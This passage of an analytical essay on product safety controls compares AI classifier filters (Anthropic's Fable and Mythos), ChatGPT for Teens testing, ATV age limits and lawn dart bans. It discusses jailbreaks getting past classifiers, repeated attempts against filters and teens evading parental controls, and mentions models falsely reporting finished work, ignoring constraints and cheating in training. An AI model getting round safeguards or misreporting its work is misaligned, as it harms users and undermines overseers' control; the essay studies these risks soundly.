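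Anthropic considered the gap in the filter minor. It found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could do everything the researchers had got Fable to do. It also said it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. With this margin, a jailbreak can get past the classifiers without obtaining anything dangerous. In Anthropic's view, the jailbreaks reported by then had reached only the margin or slightly beyond it. The company had an interest in this conclusion, though it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon.

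Anthropic and several other companies are working on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily other people can find it. A jailbreak that gives people only what an older model would give them anyway scores low on the first criterion.

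Diversion prevents harm only if the harm requires something that the weaker model receiving the request cannot do. When Fable's filter flags a request to find a vulnerability, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which may also be able to find it. Anthropic accepts this limit, since it says the classifiers are ultimately meant to stop uniquely dangerous behaviour.

Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

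A filter that detects 99 per cent of dangerous requests protects better against accidents than against attacks. Somebody who means no harm will probably make a dangerous request only once, and the filter lets through one such request in 100. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts and a 95 per cent chance within about 300. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic says that the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. But a supplier still needs to notice repeated attempts as well as block single ones. Anthropic gave this as one reason for requiring customers to let it keep all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days.

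### The share of failures that a filter leaves

Detection rates apply only to the kinds of request that a filter looks for. Let coverage, c, be the share of all severe failures that fall into those categories, and let detection, d, be the share of those that the filter catches. It prevents c × d of all failures. What remains is

share of failures left = 1 − c × d

Suppose the imaginary chatbot with 100 severe failures a week gets a filter for the categories that account for half of them, and the filter detects 99 per cent of cases in those categories. It stops 49.5 failures a week. The 0.5 it misses and the 50 in other categories remain, for a total of 50.5.

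| Coverage | Detection | Share of failures left |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 55% |
| 50% | 99% | 50.5% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50.05% |
| 90% | 90% | 19% |
| 90% | 99% | 10.9% |

Once detection is high, improving it further achieves little. Raising detection from 99 to 99.9 per cent would prevent less than one more failure every two weeks, while raising coverage from 50 to 60 per cent would prevent about ten more every week. Even perfect detection would leave a share of 1 − c of the failures, where c is coverage.

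Bing's session limit fits the same formula. Detection was almost perfect, and coverage was the share of misbehaviour that would have occurred after the fifth question.

When a filter diverts requests to a weaker model, let w be the share of the stronger model's harm that the weaker model would still do. The share of harm that remains is then 1 − c × d × (1 − w). If the filter covers half of the harm (c = 0.5), the detection rate is 99 per cent (d = 0.99) and the weaker model would do a fifth of the harm (w = 0.2), 60.4 per cent of the harm remains.

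Detection is much easier to measure than coverage. A supplier can write thousands of requests about hacking and count how many the filter catches. Measuring coverage requires a count of all severe failures, including kinds nobody has thought of. A published figure such as "over 99 per cent" is nearly always a detection rate, often for one technique or topic. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of all harm the filter prevents.

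If failures differ in severity, coverage should be measured by harm rather than by the number of cases. Fable's filters do better by this measure. Questions about dangerous viruses may be a tiny share of the conversations that end badly, but one successful biological attack could kill more people than all the other failures combined. Anthropic's choice of categories is therefore sensible for a company worried mainly about deliberate mass harm, though the filters may still fail to prevent nearly all ordinary accidents.

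### Faults that both versions share

Fable's filters deal with known kinds of misuse but don't change the underlying model. In automated tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that doesn't match what people intend. Anthropic expected Fable's level to be similar because the underlying model is the same. The company also said that Fable performs effectively the same as Mythos in sessions where no filter intervenes, which, if true, presumably means that it makes the same mistakes.

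The filters help with some misbehaviour. Anthropic's measure of misalignment includes cooperating with a user who wants to do harm, and in the covered categories a classifier can stop a request before the model cooperates. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers also check what the model writes, so they might stop an agent that began to hack into a system on its own initiative. But the filters are unlikely to catch an agent that deletes the wrong folder or falsely reports that it has finished a job, because neither looks like cybercrime, biology or distillation.

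Filters for dangerous topics also let through ordinary factual errors, such as wrong answers about tax or building regulations. *Behold Mythos!* reports a test by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Fable 5 recalled more facts than any other model tested. However, when it did not know an answer, it was comparatively likely to give a wrong one instead of admitting this, and it ranked only 15th on that measure.

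If a user had asked Fable at launch whether to stop taking an epilepsy drug, the broad biology filter would probably have sent the question to Opus 4.8. The filter has since changed, and Fable would now be more likely to answer the question itself. Either model might give good or bad advice, and the filter doesn't check which, because it is designed to detect signs that someone is trying to make a weapon.

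Fixing a fault in a shared model requires changing the model, which benefits both versions. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than Mythos 5 to ignore explicit constraints while pursuing a user's goal, and that it cheated less often during training. Fable 5.1 should have improved in the same way. But Anthropic also said that its automated tests were less informative about very long tasks and groups of agents working together. Anthropic promotes the product for these uses. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a later version that can work on a problem for days and coordinate more than a thousand other agents.

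### The cost of false alarms

Because dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests that such a filter flags are harmless. Users would soon learn to ignore a warning that was wrong so often, but a filter keeps working even when they lose patience with it, so it is better suited to rare dangers. Its false alarms still burden people who did nothing wrong.

The restrictions affected biology most. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it is hard to tell beneficial research from harmful research. Developers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the germ they want to protect people against. Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about what to allow, which reduced biology-related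 diversions by about 85 per cent in its tests. People could then use Fable to interpret laboratory results or understand symptoms. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

With the September release, the cybersecurity filters in Claude Code intervened about 60 per cent less often per session. Part of the drop came from better recognition and part from a narrower ban, since Anthropic now allowed Fable to look for vulnerabilities in software, though not to write code that exploits them. A narrower ban reduces coverage in the formula. This may have been a good trade, because finding flaws is a large part of defending software, but fewer interventions do not by themselves show that the filter has become more accurate.

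To judge that, one would also need to know how many dangerous requests each version missed. Anthropic said that the retrained biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not give a rate in the announcement. Customers can see when false alarms decline, but they cannot see the dangerous requests the classifier misses.

Filters also reduce performance on legitimate work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the same model scored 60.9 per cent as Mythos 5.1 and 55.8 per cent as Fable 5.1. The gap was much smaller on a test of scientific research, where Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent. The loss depends on how often a job resembles something forbidden, so an average over all users can hide large losses in a few professions.

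Some customers respond to these interventions by going elsewhere. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. If such customers move to a product with weaker filters, the original supplier's failure count goes down while the total harm may go up. The risk of losing customers pushes suppliers to make their filters more precise, but also to loosen them. When the danger is rare, a looser filter may look just as good as a more precise one for a long time.

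A false alarm may even cause harm. If the filter sends a sick person's question to a weaker model that makes more medical mistakes, it causes some failures while preventing others. The weaker model might also be more cautious, so the supplier would have to compare both models on the questions the filter diverts by mistake as well as those it is meant to catch.

### The arrangement under Fable 5.2

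Anthropic kept the division into two products when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. In an outside commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the two again differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive in Mythos, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations can apply for Mythos through two recently expanded programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

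In Fable 5.2, flagged requests about cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8, and those about biology go to Opus 5. Anthropic's newest Opus model, Opus 5.5, would not necessarily be a safe replacement. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6 per cent on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, while Mythos 5.1, which was available only to vetted users, scored 61.7 per cent. As ordinary models overtake earlier restricted ones, Anthropic has to put filters on them too, and security teams now also apply through the verification programme for fuller access to Opus 5.5. Diverted requests have to go to a model that is old enough to be harmless but still useful, and the gap between that model and the newest one will tend to grow.

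### Protections that depend on the interface

A model's protections may differ depending on whether people use it through the supplier's own app or through another company's product, which sends requests over a developer interface (API). In most Claude apps, a flagged request to Fable 5.2 goes to the weaker model automatically, but API customers have to configure this themselves. If they don't, a user could get a refusal instead of an answer. Someone asking about a poisoning might then get no help because the filter mistook the question for toxicology research.

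In Anthropic's own tests, the same filter affected scores differently depending on how the surrounding software handled an interruption. When safeguards interrupted Fable 5.1 during OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored zero for the task. In most of the other tests, an Opus model took over and could still complete the work.

Applying a restriction to only some accounts can weaken it. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed an API function that people had used to extract the model's reasoning for distillation. Because the function was gone, users could not get around the restriction by rewording a request, as they might with a filter. However, Anthropic at first removed it only for new accounts, because removing it from existing ones would have disrupted some customers' software. People with older accounts could keep using the function, at least until the next model.

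The 30-day storage of conversations has a similar gap. Some business customers need a guarantee that the supplier keeps none of their data. Anthropic has developed a system that monitors for misuse while the data stay on the customer's infrastructure, but until it is available, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no data retention. The classifiers can presumably still block single requests from these customers, but attacks spread over many requests would be harder to find because there is no stored record to search.

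Such gaps also complicate outside testing. In January 2024, about 50 election officials, journalists and other experts tested how five AI models answered questions that voters might ask, and judged half of the answers inaccurate. The organisers used the developer interfaces, which do not always give the same answers as the public chatbots, according to an article in the Las Vegas Sun. The results could therefore make a chatbot look worse than it was if its supplier had added protections only to the website. They still applied to products that other companies had built on the same interfaces, and voters using those products might never learn which model was answering or which protections were missing.

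## Configurations for a particular group of users

A filter like Fable's responds to what somebody asks. Suppliers can also restrict a product according to who is using it, by making a safer version for a group at higher risk, most often children. The supplier must sort people into the right group, and that group's version must prevent harm. Vetted access for professionals also requires sorting, but professionals want to prove who they are, while a 14-year-old who prefers the adult version has a reason to lie about their age.

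This control works only if people in the group get the safer version and that version prevents harm. The two combine in the same way as a filter's coverage and detection. If s is the share of the group that gets the safer version, and e is the share of harm that it prevents among those who have it, then the share of the group's harm that remains is 1 − s × e. For example, if the supplier places 90 per cent of minors correctly and the version halves the harm, 55 per cent of the harm remains.

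### All-terrain vehicles

An all-terrain vehicle (ATV) is a small off-road machine with soft tyres, handlebars and a seat that the rider straddles. In 1987 the US government sued the main distributors at the request of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, claiming that ATVs looked harmless but took great skill to ride. The distributors denied this but settled. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Consent Decree* (1988) bound them for ten years. They stopped selling three-wheeled ATVs and agreed to recommend machines with engines above 90 cubic centimetres only for people aged 16 and over, and machines with engines of 70 to 90 cubic centimetres only for people aged 12 and over. Labels on the machines gave the age limits, and buyers could take a free training course. Dealers had not signed the decree, so the distributors promised to use their "best efforts" to make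 dealers follow it.

ATV injuries then fell by about half. CPSC's *All-Terrain Vehicle Exposure, Injury, Death, and Risk Studies* (1998) estimated that emergency rooms treated 106,000 injuries in 1986 and about 54,500 in 1997, although the number of ATVs in use had nearly doubled since 1985.

| | 1985 | 1989 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries per 100 four-wheelers in use | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Injuries per 100 three-wheelers in use | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
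| Injuries per 100 ATVs of both kinds | 5.4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Three-wheelers as a share of ATVs in use | 81% | 52% | 22% |

If each type had kept its 1985 injury rate, the shift from the withdrawn three-wheelers to four-wheelers would have lowered the overall rate only from 5.4 to 4.3, just over a quarter of the actual fall. But the raw rates probably understate the danger of the three-wheeler, because different people rode the two types. After allowing for drivers' age, sex, experience and habits, CPSC found that the risk on a three-wheeler was 2.5 to 3 times as high as on a four-wheeler. At that ratio, a rough estimate is that the shift alone would have cut the injury rate by 40 to 45 per cent, and other causes must have roughly halved what was left.

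The decree was also only partly responsible for the change in design, since four-wheelers had grown more common throughout the 1980s. Distributors had to buy back only dealers' unsold three-wheelers, so about 800,000 three-wheelers were still in use in 1997.

The other causes are clearest in the rate for three-wheelers, which fell from 5.8 to 2.4 in four years. Most of these were the same machines as before, so people must have been riding them less often or more carefully. Some of the riskiest riders may have stopped riding. Between 1989 and 1997, the share of drivers with at least three years' experience rose from 73 to 83 per cent, and the share who used their ATVs for farm work, chores or other work rose from 53 to 74 per cent. Training may also have helped. About 23 per cent of drivers had taken a course or received some instruction from a dealer, compared with about 4 per cent of the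 drivers in injury accidents, though people who take a course may be more careful to begin with. *All terrain vehicle injury risks and effects regulation*, a study of drivers' behaviour and of sales before and after the decree, concluded that CPSC's actions had helped to reduce injuries, but it did not separate the decree's effect from that of the publicity around it.

### Children on adult machines

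Adults are a useful comparison group for the age limits because they got the same new four-wheelers and heard the same publicity. If the age limits had a large effect of their own, injuries to children should have fallen much faster than injuries to adults. But from 1985 to 1997, injuries to under-16s fell by 50 per cent, from 42,700 to 21,300, while injuries to everyone else fell by 47 per cent.

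Bachman judges the decree more harshly in *Manufacturer Consent Decrees had Little Effect on All-Terrain Vehicle Injuries in Children*, writing that the improvement was much less pronounced in younger riders. CPSC's national figures do not support this. Bachman was commenting on a study by Lynch and colleagues of 51 patients treated in Pittsburgh between 1991 and 1995. The study shows that injuries were still severe, including two to the spinal cord, but it has no data from before the decree.

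The age limits achieved so little because about 96 per cent of drivers under 16 rode machines meant for adults in 1997. That makes s about 4 per cent in the formula, so even a youth model that never hurt anyone would have left about 96 per cent of the harm.

When CPSC sent undercover investigators to dealers in December 1989, about 56 per cent of the dealers gave advice that contradicted the age limits. Three distributors then agreed to inspect about a quarter of their dealers undercover in each of the next two years and to discipline offenders. But many sales did not involve dealers, and by 1997, 42 per cent of household ATVs had come directly from a previous owner. Parents who bought an adult machine for their own use could also let their children ride it. CPSC's *All Terrain Vehicles; Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2005) records the staff's view that even a ban on selling adult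 machines for children's use would probably do little, partly because the agency had no power over how people used the machines.

Manufacturers also offered few ATVs designed for children. New manufacturers began to develop and market youth models only in the mid-1990s, and by 2002 these made up about 10 to 12 per cent of new ATVs. Under the industry standard, a model for children of 12 and over can reach 30 miles per hour and has a speed limiter that a parent can set to 15. In 2005 CPSC's chairman asked the staff to consider a model suited to 14-year-olds, perhaps because the existing ones were too small to appeal to them.

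The age limits may have kept some children off ATVs altogether. The share of drivers who were under 16 fell from 23 per cent in 1989 to 14 per cent in 1997. But their share of injuries did not fall (37 per cent in 1989 and 39 per cent in 1997). Either the children who still rode faced a greater risk than before, or some parents had stopped admitting that their children rode. CPSC thought such concealment was unlikely to distort the figures much.

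After the decree expired in 1998, the distributors voluntarily continued most of its measures. Injuries still rose, from 52,800 in 1997 (counted slightly differently) to 110,100 in 2001 and 136,100 in 2004. More riding explains only part of the rise, because riding hours grew by 50 per cent between 1997 and 2001 while injuries more than doubled. Engines had also grown much larger. Even so, the 2004 rate of 1.9 injuries per 100 four-wheelers was about half the 1985 rate. Three-wheelers never came back, and Kaye (2018), in *Re-Emphasizing Safety in ATV Action Plans*, notes that Congress effectively banned them in 2008.

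By 2013 injuries had fallen to 99,600, according to CPSC's *2013 Annual Report of ATV-Related Deaths and Injuries*. Children's share of ATV deaths has also fallen, from more than one in three in the early years to about one in six (ISHN, *ATV deaths top 15,000 threshold in latest government report*). Youth models and age rules may have contributed, but a growing number of adult riders would also lower the children's share. Deaths can still rise sharply, as they did for ATVs and similar off-road vehicles combined, from 744 in 2019 to 990 in 2020 (CPSC, 2024).

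### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users are moved to this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. A machine-learning model estimates age from how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, what they talk about and what age they have stated. Adults moved by mistake can switch back by proving their age to an outside verification service.

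The teen and adult versions of ChatGPT share a model, as Fable and Mythos do. The teen version adds settings, instructions and classifiers. It filters sensitive content, and the teenager cannot turn the filter off. It is also supposed to refuse romantic and violent role-play, avoid implying that it has feelings, and suggest breaks. A parent who links an account to the teenager's can set Quiet Hours, when the app does not work, and can receive an alert if the system detects signs of suicide, self-harm, violence or an eating disorder. The teenager has to agree to the link and can end it at any time.

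The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, has run the most thorough outside test so far. Its staff had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, so they could send the same prompts again after the launch. Their report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in October, covers more than 4,000 prompts and rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

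ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual role-play and generally gave no methods of self-harm or plans for eating dangerously little. Clinicians who reviewed its answers on mental health judged much of the content sound. Other protections worked only in part. When asked to act out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, ChatGPT declined in one sentence and began the scene in the next. It turned down romance but played along as a partner when a tester asked whether it was cheating on her.

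The Institute was most concerned about help in a crisis. Three psychiatrists had picked out 201 prompts that called for a hotline, a doctor or similar help. The table gives the share of ChatGPT's answers to these prompts that included each kind of advice.

| Advice in the answer | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
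| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |

The three-point drop in the last row amounts to about six prompts and could be chance. The drop in hotlines is harder to dismiss as chance, though it varied widely by topic. The share of answers naming a hotline fell from 63 to 3 per cent for prompts about depression and from 88 to 77 per cent for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4 to 58 per cent for drug use. Nearly every answer to these prompts had included follow-up questions, such as whether the teenager felt faint, but that share fell to 13 per cent.

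The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen version may not have caused these results. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both rounds would have helped separate the two explanations. The distinction hardly matters to a parent, because either way, responses from a version with "stronger" protections named a hotline less often than its predecessor's did.

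Teenagers could also undo some of the controls. A parent can set Study Hours, when ChatGPT is supposed to guide a teenager through homework instead of doing it. The setting adds "@study" to the start of each message, and a teenager who deletes this gets the finished assignment. Quiet Hours end early if the teenager changes the phone's time zone. A child lock on a car door is better designed because the child can't reach the switch while the door is shut.

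### Parental alerts

To find out what triggers an alert, the testers set up more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's. They posed as four invented teenagers and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for between a few minutes and an hour, but no alert arrived. Over weeks of testing on older accounts, they received four alerts. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The two that came after the launch arrived within an hour.

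The Institute concluded that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any one message is. OpenAI disputes the test, and ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes its reply that most of the testing may have finished "before activation of parental controls was complete". Accounts apparently have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, a detail OpenAI added to its help pages only after seeing a draft of the findings. The testers then checked and found that some of their accounts had been linked that long when tested and some had not. They kept their conclusion but did not report how many accounts were in each group.

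This leaves the cause uncertain. The new accounts had no history and had been linked only recently, so silence from most of them fits either explanation. The accounts past three hours count against OpenAI's explanation, but how strongly depends on how many there were. A test on accounts with an established link and a month of harmless homework questions would settle the matter. Such accounts would also be closer to those of most real families than new accounts are.

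The Institute reports that some mental-health apps for teenagers led to a faster alert, with a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. But alerting a parent is not always safe. One of the teenagers invented by the testers lived with an abusive father, and telling him about her conversation might have put her in more danger. A supplier who lowers the threshold for alerts will reach more abusive parents as well as more parents who can help.

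The tester has interests that could affect its findings. Common Sense Media campaigns for state laws on children's use of AI, and a damning result helps that cause. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) presents the Institute's findings together with a demand that OpenAI limit ChatGPT to adults for now. Common Sense Media also receives money from OpenAI and announced a joint effort with it in January 2026, which might bias it in OpenAI's favor. The Institute says it has full editorial independence. Its counts of hotlines and alerts are easier to trust than its overall rating, which depends on how it weighs different harms.

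### Errors in estimating age

An imaginary service with 100 million users, a tenth of them minors, shows what sorting errors mean at scale. Suppose its screen catches 90 per cent of the minors and misplaces 5 per cent of the adults. It misses 1 million minors and restricts 4.5 million adults, who make up a third of the people in the teen version. The supplier can make the screen stricter or more lenient, but only by exchanging one kind of error for the other. (All the rates in this table are assumptions.)

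| Screen | Minors caught | Adults misplaced | Minors missed | Adults restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 1% | 3 million | 0.9 million |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 1 million | 4.5 million |
| Strict | 98% | 20% | 0.2 million | 18 million |

The minors a screen misses are unlikely to be a random sample. A teenager who gives a false birth date may want the conversations that the teen version blocks. If the million missed minors are three times as likely to come to harm as the other nine million, they account for a quarter of the harm. A teen version that halves the harm to the minors who use it then leaves 62.5 per cent of the total, compared with 55 per cent under the simple formula.

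The Institute's testers also tried to trigger OpenAI's age estimate. On several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, they sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Finally, they wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its answers, but the accounts never moved to the teen version.

So few accounts cannot establish an error rate. If there were five and the system missed all of them, it could still be catching up to 45 per cent of such users. The testers were also adults, and their patterns of use may have shown it. But even so small a test showed that the system did not act when users said they were 13, which is the plainest evidence it could get. Acting on such statements would have a drawback too, because adults sometimes write that they are 13 when they are joking or working on a story. Asking these users to verify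 their age might be a reasonable compromise.

The Institute would prefer to treat every user as a minor until they prove otherwise. In the hypothetical service, if 60 per cent of adults verified their age and 2 per cent of minors got past the check, the supplier would fail to restrict only 200,000 minors but would restrict 36 million adults. Tens of millions of other adults would have to provide proof of age even to ask harmless questions, such as how to cook a dish.

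Some protections don't require a supplier to sort adults from minors. Giving a hotline number to anyone who writes about suicide hardly inconveniences an adult, so a supplier can do it for everyone and avoid mistaking adults for minors or minors for adults. Sorting is worth the errors only for restrictions that adults would mind, such as a ban on romantic fiction.

### Excluding the group

A supplier that cannot make a safe version for a group of users can exclude the group. Character.AI did this in November 2025, when it ended open-ended chat for minors. The supplier then no longer has to make a restricted version safe, but the control depends entirely on correctly identifying who belongs to the group. Those users also have more reason to evade the check than if they were offered a restricted version.

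In the imaginary service with the middle screen, a teen version that halves the harm leaves 55 per cent of it. Exclusion leaves 10 per cent, which falls on the minors the screen misses, if the other nine million stay away. If half of those nine million come back posing as adults, the harm is again 55 per cent. If the teen version prevented 90 per cent of the harm, exclusion would do worse once more than a tenth of the nine million came back. The case for excluding minors therefore weakens as the teen version improves.

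This comparison leaves out harm on other products, and teenagers may move to one with fewer protections. It also leaves out what teenagers lose when they are excluded. A teenager probably loses less without chats with invented characters than without a tool that explains algebra when no one at home can help. Character.AI's measure was also narrower than a full ban, because it applied to only one kind of use.

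The record with ATVs suggests that advice alone does little to keep a group from using a product. American paediatricians recommend that no child under 16 ride an ATV, but *All-terrain vehicle exposure and the association of certified training* cites a statewide study in which more than three-quarters of young adolescents had ridden one. Fowler's proposal to limit ChatGPT to adults would also achieve little if it relied on the current age screen, which the Institute's testers failed to trigger, so it depends on the stronger age checks that Fowler also asks for.

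### Whether parents become less watchful

A safer version for teenagers might increase harm overall by reassuring parents too much. Suppose that the version prevents 30 per cent of the harm and watchful parents prevent 40 per cent of the rest, leaving 42 per cent. If the parents stop watching because they trust the version, 70 per cent remains, which is more than the 60 per cent that would remain with watchful parents and no safer version. In this example, however, the version would still reduce harm unless parents became almost two-thirds less effective at preventing it.

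The Institute warns that ChatGPT for Teens could give parents false confidence, especially since a child's chatbot may mention the child's age while the teen protections are off. This is plausible, but the Institute tested software and did not measure what parents believed or did. In an earlier commentary, *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the Institute says that parental controls do not help most families because people do not understand or adopt them. A control cannot give false confidence to parents who have never heard of it, although the name "ChatGPT for Teens" might still reassure them.

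ATVs provide some indirect evidence. Parents who ignored the age limits still took some precautions. In 1997, 66 per cent of drivers under 16 always wore a helmet, compared with 19 per cent of those aged 16 to 24. If the move to four-wheelers had made families much more careless, the injury rate on these machines would probably not have fallen by nearly two-thirds.

The distributors could not sell ATVs as safe. Under the decree, dealers had to display a poster four feet square showing how many people had died on ATVs, and update it every year. OpenAI's announcement, by contrast, tells parents about protections that are on by default. The behavior of families who bought ATVs from dealers displaying that poster is therefore a poor guide to how families will treat a chatbot that its supplier recommends for teenagers.

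Alerts create a particular risk of this kind because a parent may take the absence of an alert as good news. Suppose that 1 teenager in 100 tells the chatbot about a crisis in a given month. If the alerts catch half of these cases, a month without an alert lowers the chance that a particular child has done so from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 200. If they catch a tenth, the chance falls only to about 1 in 111, so the parent has learned almost nothing. Parents cannot tell how many cases the alerts catch, since OpenAI has not published figures on how well each feature works.

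## Limiting what the product may be used for

Use scoping limits what anyone may use a product for and under what conditions, whereas a version for teenagers limits who uses it. The supplier identifies the uses in which a severe failure is most likely or would do the most harm, and tries to keep the product out of them. The product itself doesn't change, so it fails as often as before in the remaining uses.

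The arithmetic is the same as for a filter. If u is the share of severe failures that occur in forbidden uses, and k is the share of those uses that the limit stops, the share of failures left is 1 − u × k. The imaginary chatbot's use limit prevented 80 per cent of severe failures, which is an ambitious figure. Even if 90 per cent of the failures occurred in forbidden uses, the limit would have to stop 89 per cent of those uses to achieve that. If it stopped only half of them, it would prevent 45 per cent of the failures.

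### Three strengths of limit

A supplier can put a limit in an instruction, in a contract term that it monitors, or in a technical lock.

| Strength | Example | Who enforces it | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A label telling adults to keep a game away from children | The user | Usually nothing, unless somebody gets hurt |
| Contract term with monitoring | Terms that forbid medical advice without a professional's review | The supplier | A warning or loss of access, if the supplier notices |
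| Technical lock | A driving system that engages only on mapped motorways | The product | The forbidden use does not start |

A contract term gives the supplier a right to act, but by the time it notices a breach the forbidden use has already begun. Suppose a company would make 2,000 forbidden requests in a year and the supplier closes its account after 200. The monitoring prevents 90 per cent of that company's exposure, provided the company doesn't open another account or move to a competitor. Without monitoring, a contract term works much like an instruction, except that the supplier can respond if a breach becomes public. (What a breach does to the user's legal claims is a separate question.)

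A lock works even if users don't notice or obey the limit, but the product must be able to detect whether a use falls within it. A car can use a map to check whether it is on a motorway. A language model that summarises an X-ray report cannot detect whether a radiologist will check the summary before anyone acts on it, and that may be the condition the supplier wants to enforce.

### Lawn darts

A lawn dart is about a foot long, with a weighted body, a metal shaft at the front and plastic fins at the back. Players throw it underhand at a target on the grass, where it lands tip first and sticks. In 1970 the FDA proposed to ban lawn darts, but after a petition it settled for a conditional ban. Manufacturers could still sell the darts as a game of skill for adults if they kept them out of toy shops and toy departments and put a warning label on the packages. The label, which CPSC quoted in a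 later safety alert, included a warning about serious or fatal injury and an instruction to keep the darts out of reach of children.

Limits on the use of lawn darts had poor results. According to a statement by Commissioner Anne Graham (CPSC, 1988), about 6,100 people went to hospital emergency rooms with lawn dart injuries from 1978 to 1986. About 81 per cent of them were under 15, and half were under ten. Three children, aged 4, 7 and 13, are known to have died.

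The limit failed mainly because the buyer and the user were different people. Parents bought the darts in sports shops, as the rules allowed, and children played with them at home. According to the findings that accompany the ban, children were playing with the darts in all 25 injury reports that included information about the users (CPSC, 2016). These reports were not a random sample, so some adults may well have had accidents too. Still, the reports are hard to reconcile with the idea that the darts had become an adult game.

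The label also gave less protection than its wording suggests. The tips did not look sharp enough to go through a skull, and the danger came from the dart's weight, speed and narrow shaft and the thinness of a child's skull. A parent who saw the tip after reading about "fatal injury" on the box might reasonably have thought the manufacturer was being cautious. Some of the injured were bystanders, who had no reason to read the box.

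Most families who owned a set of darts probably never saw a serious accident, which would have reassured people further. Sales were between 1 million and 1.5 million units a year, compared with about 670 emergency-room injuries, about 25 of which led to a hospital stay. Since the darts last for years, many more were in use than were sold in a single year.

### Commissioner Dawson's dissent

In October 1987, having already asked the industry for five improvements to labelling and marketing, CPSC began the process of writing new rules. Graham moved for a ban on 2 March 1988, but the other commissioners preferred the milder measures and taking repeat offenders to court. On 25 May the chairman, Terrence Scanlon, sided with Graham, and the commission voted two to one to develop a ban.

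Carol Dawson voted against the ban. She wrote that she would not buy, make or sell the darts herself, but that she was "not prepared to make that absolute choice for every other American". A ban was the commission's most extreme measure, and she thought it should come only after the others had failed. She believed they had not yet been tried thoroughly.

She had a good case on that last point. CPSC's surveys had found numerous shops selling lawn darts without the label or in the wrong department, so the 1970 rules had never operated as written. To settle a complaint that it had broken those rules, the large retailer Sears had finally agreed at the end of March to stop selling the darts. The commission was abandoning its tougher programme 12 weeks after voting for it. Nobody could tell from the 6,100 injuries alone how many came from a bad rule and how many from bad enforcement.

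Other evidence suggests that better enforcement would not have been enough. Scanlon noted that the most recent death involved no violation of the rules. CPSC's technical staff had concluded that selling the darts only to adults does not prevent children from using them, and a sports shop that followed the rules would still have sold them to parents. Enforcement could have reduced the number of sets that adults bought as toys by mistake, but it could not have stopped a seven-year-old from getting at a set stored in the garage.

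Dawson's argument about freedom is harder to answer, because adults who played carefully did lose something. The commission replied that they could get similar enjoyment from other games. It also looked for a redesign, using a performance test to separate dangerous darts from safe ones, but decided that no such test was feasible. The product's value therefore mattered a great deal to the outcome. A drug with the same injury record and no substitute might have deserved several more years of tighter rules.

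The final vote, in late October, was two to nothing, with Dawson abstaining (CPSC, 1988). Congress had passed its own ban a week before. Sales became illegal on 19 December 1988, but the ban did not include a recall of the lawn dart sets already in people's homes, as the Los Angeles Times' *Consumer Commission Moves to Ban Lawn Darts by End of Year* reported. Even a ban on sales does not prevent harm from durable products that people already own. In 1997 a dart pierced the skull of a seven-year-old boy in Indiana and injured his brain, and CPSC had to ask parents again to destroy any darts they still had.

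### Driver assistance and the roads it was designed for

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. In its manuals, Tesla instructed drivers to use the steering function only on motorways and similar roads without cross traffic. For years, however, the car did not enforce this instruction, and drivers could switch the function on almost anywhere the car could detect lane markings.

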